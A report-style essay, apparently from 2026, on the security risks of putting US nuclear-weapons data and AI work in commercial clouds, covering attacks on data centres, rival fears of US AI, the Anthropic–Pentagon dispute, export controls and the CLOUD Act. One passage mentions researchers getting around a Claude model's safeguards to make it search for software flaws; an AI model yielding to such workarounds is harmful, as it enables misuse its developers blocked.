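The strikes do show that a government at war may treat a cloud company's buildings as targets even when it is unsure what they contain. If a building held weapons data, an attacker would have a better legal argument for striking it. As Just Security explains, the law of war allows an attack on a building whose use contributes effectively to military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is then a lawful target, including any civilian servers inside. Under that view, a company that processed military intelligence in the same building as bank records could expose the bank's servers to lawful attack. An air-gapped government cloud in its own building avoids most of this problem.

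Cheap drones reached the Gulf sites from Iran, but a country that attacked a data centre inside the United States would have to accept the risk of a very large war. It would also gain little, because destroying NNSA's cloud would delay repairs and new designs without disabling any deployed missile.

An enemy might also strike such a site to stop the AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project, or even bomb its data centres, to prevent the rival from gaining overwhelming power. They think this threat could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. Their argument is weaker if the data centre also supports nuclear weapons, because the victim might mistake a limited strike on an AI project for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. A strike on NNSA's planned 1-gigawatt AI data centre would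 be especially ambiguous because the centre would stand at the Savannah River Site, which processes tritium, a radioactive gas used in US warheads.

Large AI data centres can't be hidden, because they have fixed, known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia have modelled how rivals might attack each other's centres, though without numerical simulation. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes the model and notes that Iran also threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but didn't attack it. The Emirates are now considering underground and more widely scattered facilities. For NNSA, the most useful lesson is probably that a disaster in one region could destroy its files if the only copies are there. Amazon's experience in Bahrain shows that several nearby buildings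 may count as one place in wartime.

### Fear of a rival's AI

In November 2026 the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and found widespread worry that American AI could help US forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. According to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review, researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences imagined the United States cutting the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under 90 seconds. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China feared that any weapon that moved or came out of hiding could be attacked immediately.

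Small arsenals are sensitive to such improvements. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have about 1,800 each in service and thousands more in storage. Suppose an attack on a force of 600 warheads destroys 90% of them, leaving 60. If better targeting raises that to 97%, only 18 survive. A force of 1,800 would still have 54 after the same improvement, nearly as many as the smaller force had before it. Chinese scholars have long worried that the United States could then intercept the surviving weapons. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that if very few Chinese weapons survived a first strike, a small number of interceptors would be enough to stop them.

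A frightened government could build more missiles, keep them ready to launch sooner, or refuse to limit them. China is already building more, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian report on the same review, Beijing has not accepted President Trump's calls to join arms-control commitments, and fear for its smaller arsenal could make it more reluctant. When the Chinese, American and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they discussed nuclear risks but not AI in nuclear weapons.

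Rivals' fear could upset deterrence even if it is mistaken. Acton writes that the risk of accidental escalation from hacking depends on whether the potential target believes an attack could succeed. NNSA's publicity may therefore alarm rivals more than any leak would, because it advertises how quickly AI and supercomputers now help its engineers develop weapons technology.

Still, the Chinese studies are mostly about how armed forces could use AI to find missiles, choose targets and make decisions in a crisis. Using AI to design warheads at Los Alamos wouldn't help the United States find truck-mounted missiles in the Chinese countryside. Better warheads could make it easier to destroy hardened silos, and China has built about 320 new ones, but better accuracy or intelligence would probably matter more.

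Official Chinese statements have a similar emphasis. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about US plans to use AI companies' tools to look for weaknesses in Chinese power grids and other networks. In reply, the ministry called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The same month, China's defence ministry warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway", according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control also covered AI, along with outer space and cyberspace. These statements concern military AI in general, not nuclear data held by cloud companies.

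Russian officials have concentrated on older complaints. Mail.ru's *Гатилов* reports that Gennady Gatilov, a Russian diplomat, accused the United States of using supposed Russian and Chinese advances as an excuse to modernise its own bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming arms-control talks with the United States. The Topwar article discusses OpenAI's model at Los Alamos directly, but in a surprisingly calm tone. It describes the model as a tool for calculation and reports that some experts reject the idea of an AI arms race with China. Topwar is an enthusiasts' website and can't speak for the Russian government, which may not publish what worries it most.

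China's build-up is also hard to blame on AI, because President Xi began it about ten years ago, long before Los Alamos installed o3. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found international experts divided over whether China was responding to military threats, such as US missile defences and precise conventional weapons, or had other ambitions. AI may strengthen an existing fear without having caused it. If China would have built the same missiles anyway, taking nuclear data out of commercial clouds would do little to slow the build-up.

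### How much can a nuclear force afford to reveal?

A large and varied nuclear force can still deter after many of its secrets leak. An enemy that knew the exact design of every American warhead, the position of every silo and the number of bombers at every base would still have to find the submarines at sea, each of which can carry 20 missiles with several warheads apiece. Acton therefore sees less danger that spying on US forces would make Washington fear losing its whole deterrent, though Washington might still take the spying as a sign that an enemy was about to use nuclear weapons. China, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have less confidence in their forces, so a leak that the United States could tolerate might alarm them if it happened to their own systems.

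Some openness can make deterrence more stable. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear forces, exchanged data about them, and let inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles. This made it harder for either side to exaggerate the other's strength. Acton recounts that such inspections seemed far-fetched for much of the Cold War and came only after decades of smaller steps, beginning with a hotline between the two capitals. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia said it intended to keep to the limits, but its compliance is harder to check without inspections.

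Governments must now rely more on satellites and spies to find out what the other side is doing. Nuclear powers have a defensive reason to watch one another, because evidence that nobody is preparing to attack can calm a crisis. Not every leak is therefore destabilising. A stolen stockpile total, for example, might reassure a rival that had imagined a much larger force.

Theft is nevertheless a poor substitute for inspection. A government that invites inspectors in chooses what to show them, knows what they have seen, and usually gets to inspect the other side in return. After a theft, it may not know whether the intruders took a harmless count of its weapons or the procedures for sending launch orders, so it has to plan for the worst. The most useful disclosures concern how many weapons a country has and how it keeps them under control. Disclosing the weapons' live positions or the details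 of communication networks is much more dangerous, because an attacker can use that information to stop retaliation.

### Which fears have the best evidence?

The ranking below is a judgement based on how well the evidence supports each danger and how closely that evidence relates to nuclear data held by companies. The top two are fairly close.

| Rank | Danger | Best evidence | Main weakness | Nuclear data required |
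|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fear of a rival's AI | More than 100 Chinese studies | Mostly about finding missiles, not laboratory research | None |
| 2 | Attacks on data centres | Iran's strikes and permanent data loss | No known nuclear data at the sites, and no known effect on deterrence | None, though it could make a site a better target |
| 3 | Misread espionage | Well-developed theory and the mistaken suspicion of Iraq in 1998 | No known case of nuclear escalation | None |
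| 4 | Exposed forces | Clear military logic | No sign that companies hold live positions | Location or command data |
| 5 | Doubt about warheads | Heavy reliance on simulation | No known tampering, and several ways to check | Test and simulation data |

Ranking the events by potential damage would change the order considerably. The exposure of nuclear forces would come first, because an enemy who could destroy nearly every launcher might be tempted to try, and the owner might be tempted to fire before losing them. It ranks fourth only because there is no public sign that any company holds the necessary data. One confirmed contract to store launcher positions or nuclear command data would move it up the list.

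The three best-supported dangers arise from what rivals believe about American AI and from putting valuable AI systems close to nuclear work. Guerra and Khlaaf's warning about destabilisation concentrates on companies possessing secrets, but none of these dangers requires that. Better encryption would do little to reduce them. It would help more to keep commercial AI development out of the weapons laboratories' networks and buildings, and to tell rivals which nuclear tasks the government does not give to AI.

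## Who has leverage, the company or its government?

In the clearest public test so far, the government had more leverage than the company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months. But the replacement took longer than planned, and Anthropic still prospered. The dispute was also over an AI model, and nobody has yet seen a similar one with the owner of a cloud that stores warhead designs.

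Leverage here means the ability to get one's way by threatening the other side with a loss. A provider might have leverage because it holds secret data, because its service is hard to replace, or because it sets the terms for using its product. Holding the data is probably the weakest source of leverage. A company that threatened to publish Restricted Data would be threatening a serious crime, and a threat to withhold the files would work only if NNSA had no usable copies. Anthropic had almost no leverage of this kind, since it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude. But its product was hard to replace, and it tried to set terms for its use.

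### A disputed answer about a missile

Anthropic reached the military's classified networks in late 2024. It had help from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in the company and already ran clouds for the intelligence agencies. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be working on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

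In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a person deciding to.

The best-known episode in the negotiations was a hypothetical question about a nuclear attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* gives both sides' accounts. A defence official said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently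 false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

Michael later gave a narrower account in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. The newspaper dates the missile conversation to January, so these may have been different meetings. The two sides may also have meant different things by missile defence. A system in which a person decides to fire would not break Anthropic's rules, but one that fired by itself might need an exception. In either case, the question was about intercepting an enemy's missile, not about launching American ones or anyone's access to nuclear data.

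### The order to stop using Claude

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers and would give none of them a veto. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

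Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to order the wider boycott.

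The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic was the first American company to be given that label, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and told him they were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, but argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should choose among lawful uses. Thayer (2026) added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, that a critical supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. Commanders can't rely on a tool when planning an operation if the company that supplies it may object to the plan.

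Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with scattered personal data. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Anthropic's leverage depended largely on how easily the Pentagon could have switched to another model. If one had been ready, Anthropic's bans would have been ordinary conditions of sale that the Pentagon could have avoided by buying elsewhere. Without one, a private company was in practice limiting what an army could do during a war. Michael conceded in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

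### What happened to nuclear work

Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors, turned down a request to authorise Claude and said its use was "strictly prohibited". The effect on warhead research was probably small, because Los Alamos was using OpenAI's o3, which the order did not cover. The published instructions don't identify the NNSA projects that stopped, so it is unclear whether they included work on the nuclear misuse filter.

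On 26 March Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, temporarily blocked the orders. Staff at the health department regained access to Claude and their old conversations, as TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reported. NNSA does not appear to have announced whether it lifted its stop-work orders, or whether Livermore's 10,000 staff can use Claude again. In August Lin ruled that the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the president's orders. Both agencies can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

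In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reported that officials were to give priority to removing them from critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Despite this priority, some headlines emphasised that the memo allowed exemptions, which could suggest that the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude in its most important systems.

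Davies would consider an exemption only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", and only if the applicant submitted a plan for limiting the risk. A nuclear command could have applied, but no public report shows that one did. The memo also does not prove that Claude was in any nuclear system, because Davies may simply have listed the missions for which she thought a compromised supplier would be most dangerous.

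### Seven months to remove one model

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April, a week after Lin's order, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. She left out the phrase describing Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed the second memo in July.

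Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Pentagon had moved its main intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, months earlier. The department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products around the start of October, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for research and intelligence the week before. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's story, quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, as saying the delay showed how hard a model is to remove once it is built into other systems.

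Some of those seven months had little to do with lock-in, dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or slow to replace. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The Pentagon was also fighting a war with Iran and using Claude in the operation. In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Seven months was still quicker than the year or more that anonymous officials had expected the whole move to take.

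The Pentagon has not published how much the switch cost. Scientific American reported that technicians can exchange one model for another in minutes. Connecting the new model to other software, getting security approval and retraining people take much longer. Users learn from experience which of a model's answers to distrust, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while a new model made different ones. Contractors also might not have known that a program they bought from another company used Claude.

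Michael said that military users liked the newer OpenAI models better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was much faster than either. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as an improvement. An unnamed official told Vincent that four hours of work on government computers took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed missing features, such as software agents and access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the choice of model.

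The seven months also show only how long an orderly departure took, with Claude staying in use while its replacements arrived. A customer whose supplier suddenly stopped providing the service would have to go without it until another was installed.

NNSA would probably find it harder to leave Amazon than the Pentagon found it to leave Anthropic. A model takes in text and returns text, so a rival's model can often replace it. A cloud is harder to replace because it stores the customer's files, accounts and permissions, and engineers may have built their design programs around tools that only that cloud offers. The Pentagon also had several rival models to choose from, while NNSA has announced only one cloud approved for Secret/Restricted Data. That cloud opened about six months after NNSA's trial with Amazon began. If approving a second provider took as long, NNSA could not start moving its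 files until then.

### Two courts, two laws

Both courts considered whether the Pentagon could call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but under different laws. The law in the California case defined the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin ruled on 27 August that this did not describe a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

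The federal appeals court in Washington applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which "any person" can pose a risk by manipulating a product. The judges ruled two to one on 25 September that Anthropic had done this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but treated its motives as irrelevant, and said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

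The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism was the main reason, whereas the appeals judges blamed the failed contract talks and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy. The timing of the orders and Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" are strong evidence for Lin's view. The appeals court's explanation is also plausible, because the Pentagon had demanded the same contract terms for months before the quarrel became public. The appeals ruling matters more for leverage because it lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though not out of the rest of the government.

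The ruling could also apply to many other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay or can send updates. Every cloud provider can do both. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, warned that the government could next designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms it disliked. In October, a group of former officials told the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November.

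### The government's other tools

Governments have several ways to put pressure on a provider, and the US government used or threatened most of them in 2026.

| Tool | What the government can do | Use against AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Decide which companies and employees may do secret work | Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting |
| Contract terms | Refuse to buy unless the supplier accepts its conditions | Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" into all the Pentagon's AI contracts |
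| Supply-chain designation | Bar a company from defence systems and from contractors' defence work | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Order a company to put the government's needs first | Threatened against Anthropic, not used |
| Export controls | Forbid a company to give foreigners access to a product | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, mostly to make factories fill government orders first. Experts disagreed about whether the government could use it to make Anthropic hand over a version of Claude without restrictions. If no such version exists, the government would be ordering the company to train a new product, which goes well beyond giving government orders priority. A court might never have to decide the question, because the threat alone could persuade a more cautious company to give in.

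Export controls proved more powerful than the procurement ban. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released only days before. Anthropic said it could comply only by taking both down for everyone. A report from Amazon researchers had worried the government because they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to look for security flaws in software (Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and other companies' models could find them too (CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

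The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future ones, and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* (Frenkel and Swanson) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. Even then, only American organisations that the government had approved could use Mythos 5. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers because the administration asked it to.

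The Pentagon's designation deprived Anthropic of one group of customers, while the Commerce Department had stopped it from selling its best products to anybody. Amazon, which also played a part, was Anthropic's main cloud supplier and a major investor. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, but the episode shows that an AI company can depend on a cloud provider as well as on a government.

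### What the companies have on their side

Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, told Amazon's conference in June that the government "can no longer set the pace — set the terms", FedScoop reported. He was right about the pace but understated the government's power to set terms. That same day, the Commerce Department restored two models it had forced off the market, having set the conditions for their return.

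Amazon plans to build $50 billion of government capacity, including 1.3 gigawatts of computing for AI, according to MeriTalk. NNSA's contract for its trial with Amazon is worth at most $30.7 million, less than a tenth of 1% of that sum. Losing NNSA as a customer would therefore do Amazon little financial harm, but NNSA would struggle without Amazon. The federal government as a whole has much more leverage, because Amazon is building some of this capacity for Secret and Top Secret data and could not easily rent those isolated data centres to anyone else. NNSA would have more bargaining power if it negotiated together with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

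Anthropic's size made it easier to refuse, because a rich company can afford to lose one customer. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, and in November the company listed on the stock market at a value of almost $2 trillion. But even a rich company is vulnerable if the government scares away its other customers. Anthropic had told the California court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also reported that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about being associated with it.

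Anthropic's strongest asset was a better product. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos for cyberattacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk. In November, Michael repeated that label in an interview but said only that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

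Companies also gain influence by working closely with officials. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four contracts provide for information to flow both ways, and the companies are expected to help shape how the military uses their products. An official who relies on a company's engineers to explain what a model can do may accept the company's preferences even if it makes no threats.

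### When a provider cuts off a customer

The best example of a company cutting off a security agency comes from Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, the country's military electronic intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. It said that its rules forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and that its investigation had relied on its own business records, not the customer's files.

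Microsoft enforced its terms on a foreign military without reading any data. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon, because it did not run the systems Claude was on.

The cut-off was limited. Microsoft went on selling Israel other services, including cybersecurity, and according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere soon after the story came out in August. A customer with a few weeks' warning and another provider can save its data, even if it loses some of its tools. NNSA would be in a stronger position in one respect, because an American company that abandoned American warhead data would face all the penalties in the table above. But NNSA would find it harder to switch providers, because it could not move that data to just any commercial cloud with space.

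### Contractors have run the laboratories since 1943

Private organisations have handled America's nuclear secrets since the Manhattan Project. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006. The telephone company AT&T managed Sandia for more than 40 years, Lockheed Martin took over in the 1990s, and a subsidiary of Honeywell has run it since 2017. Most people who design American warheads therefore work for contractors and are not civil servants.

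The usual arrangement protects the government because the government owns the land, buildings, equipment and records, and pays the contractor to manage them. After a series of management and security failures at Los Alamos, the Energy Department opened the contract to competing bids. A new company took over in 2006 and another in 2018. Each time, most of the scientists kept their jobs and the files stayed where they were.

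| | Contractor that runs a laboratory | Cloud provider | AI model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it owns | Very little on the site | Usually the data centre, and the software that runs it | The model |
| Importance of nuclear work to its business | Often the only reason the operating company exists | Tiny | Tiny |
| What happens if the government replaces it | Staff, machines and files stay | Files must move, and some programs need rebuilding | A new model needs tests and approval, and users must relearn |
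| Who limits how the weapons programme uses its work | Government | Government and provider, by contract | Government and supplier, by contract |

The cloud differs from the older arrangement because essential equipment belongs to a company with many other customers. Honeywell can't take Sandia's computers with it when its contract ends, but Amazon would normally keep its data centre. Los Alamos is in between, because it owns the supercomputer that runs o3 but needs OpenAI for a better model. NNSA could make the cloud more like the older arrangement by owning the building and machines, keeping its own copies of the files, and securing the right to hire the cleared staff if the provider left.

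Contractors have had leverage too. A laboratory's managers know far more about its warheads than the officials who supervise them, and for decades the government had no practical alternative to the University of California. Dependence on private experts is therefore an old problem, but a commercial cloud weakens the government's safeguard, which is its ability to remove a contractor while keeping almost everything the contractor worked with.

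### Does the dispute show entrenched corporate power?

The dispute is poor evidence that AI companies have entrenched power over a nuclear-armed government. A company with entrenched power could refuse a demand and remain a supplier because the government would have no alternative. When Anthropic refused, it lost its place as a supplier, and other companies were eager to take the work. Several had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

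The Pentagon replaced one company by turning to several of its competitors, which suggests that the government depends on the industry as a whole more than on any single company. The Pentagon can now make these companies compete with one another, but it can't easily do without the whole group. If every leading company insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them, force the companies to drop them, or use a worse model. This is plausible, since OpenAI also wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into its contract, and the Pentagon signed it.

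Using more suppliers adds a security risk that is especially serious for nuclear data. Each additional company with access to a classified network has its own staff, software and updates, any of which could let a thief in. NNSA could reduce Amazon's leverage by keeping a second cloud ready, but it would then have to trust two outside companies with warhead designs.

Guerra and Khlaaf expect the public and governments to lose power together as companies gain it. In this case the interests of the public and the government were less closely aligned. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have protected Americans from their own government, although the company was unelected and could have dropped the ban at any time. When the Pentagon won, it gained freedom of action and the public lost that protection.

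None of this settles whether Amazon or the government has leverage over the weapons cloud. It would suggest that Amazon had entrenched power if NNSA had to accept a price rise because it could not move, or dropped a security requirement because Amazon objected. Neither is publicly known to have happened, but the contract terms are secret and the cloud is probably too new for either side to have tested its leverage.

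## Does it widen the gap between states?

AI and cloud computing will probably widen the gap between states, mainly in favour of countries that have run many reactors for decades and can train AI on the records. American law poses a smaller but real problem for America's allies. NNSA depends on Amazon, but the US government can punish Amazon if it breaks the rules. A British or French agency in the same position would depend on both Amazon and a foreign government with power over Amazon.

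Most countries have few large cloud providers to choose from. In 2025 eight companies, all American or Chinese, had about three-quarters of the world market, according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had almost two-thirds.

### How far American law reaches

US judges have long been able to issue warrants requiring technology companies to disclose stored communications, if there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. Microsoft fought one such warrant because the emails were on a server in Ireland. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a company served with such a warrant must now hand over any data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Global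 Data Review (2019) noted that the law covers cloud storage as well as email and messaging.

*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* explains that US courts decide whether a company has "control" of data by asking whether it has the practical ability to obtain the data, and that they routinely order American parent companies to produce files held by foreign subsidiaries. It cites *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) as evidence that the CLOUD Act mostly wrote existing court practice into law. Storing data in Paris therefore gives little legal protection if engineers in Seattle can open the files.

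it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed* reported that Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. Eleven months later Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry, also under oath, that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. She stressed that the CLOUD Act requires a judge and a specific serious crime, and does not allow bulk access (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The statements can both be true, because Carniaux was talking about what the law permits, while de Bilbao was describing what has happened so far.

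The CLOUD Act is a clumsy way to collect another country's nuclear secrets because it can be used only in criminal investigations, but it could still expose some. For example, if US prosecutors suspected a European reactor builder of passing American technology to a country under sanctions, they might seek a warrant for the builder's design files.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is better suited to spying. It lets US agencies make American companies help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and a court approves the general procedures but not each target. A witness at another hearing of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, warned that such laws allow access that is both legal and secret, and compared Section 702 with China's 2017 intelligence law. The head of a French subsidiary might never learn that its American parent had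 received a secret order.

The CLOUD Act makes companies disclose data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's technology committee, has called it a legal "kill switch", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), but this confuses the power to demand data with the power to cut off service. To cut off a foreign customer, Washington would more likely use sanctions or export controls, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself.

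### What encryption changes

If the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider served with a warrant can hand over stored files only in encrypted form. The CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make a company decrypt data. But an American provider could still have readable prompts or logs. For instance, under its contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, Britain's financial regulator holds the encryption keys to its most sensitive data, but Palantir's software still has to read whatever the regulator asks it to analyse (Henrys, *Palantir to access sensitive UK financial data*).

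A customer can also put a local company between itself and the American one. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* shows that the same legal power has quite different results depending on the cloud's design. In a "Data Trust", one of its three models, the company that manages the network cannot open the files. The table gives the likely results of a US warrant, though a court might decide a particular case differently.

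| Arrangement | What the American company could hand over |
|---|---|
| It stores the files and holds the keys | Readable files |
| It stores the files, and the customer keeps the keys on its own device | Scrambled files, and any readable prompts or logs it has kept |
| A separate European company runs a cloud built with its software | Nothing, if it really has no way in |
| The customer uses its own computers | Nothing |

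### Britain

Britain uses American companies for some of its most secret defence computing. In September 2025 the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* announced a £400 million Google contract that will help intelligence specialists share classified information with the United States. According to Google Cloud (2025), the cloud is air-gapped and the data stays on British territory, but a dedicated Google team in Britain will manage the technology. The government says its critical data remains under "direct UK control", but neither announcement explains who holds the encryption keys.

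Three months later the UK Ministry of Defence (2025) published a notice that it planned to give Palantir a £240.6 million contract for software that supports "live operational decision making" at several levels of classification. Those decisions could in principle involve nuclear forces, but the notice does not mention them.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds British warheads, buys from American companies too. In 2016 it signed up for Workday's finance and personnel software, which runs in a public cloud, as The Register's *UK nuke warhead builders shift IT gear into public cloud* (2016) reported. In 2023 it paid Microsoft £497,584 to help connect its systems to the Azure cloud, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts. EntServ UK, part of the American firm DXC Technology, manages AWE's cloud services and on-site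 systems under a £75 million contract that runs until 2029, also listed on Contracts Finder (2025).

The most disputed contracts are with Palantir. In *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site The Nerve, Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026) found £15 million of Palantir "cloud support" for AWE on a government purchasing dashboard. They also found £250,000 of Palantir software for the team responsible for submarine reactors. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny the AWE contracts, and "cloud support" could mean anything from hosting files to helping staff use a program. According to Data Center Dynamics, AWE has its own supercomputer for simulating warheads, so there is no reason to assume Palantir has received warhead designs.

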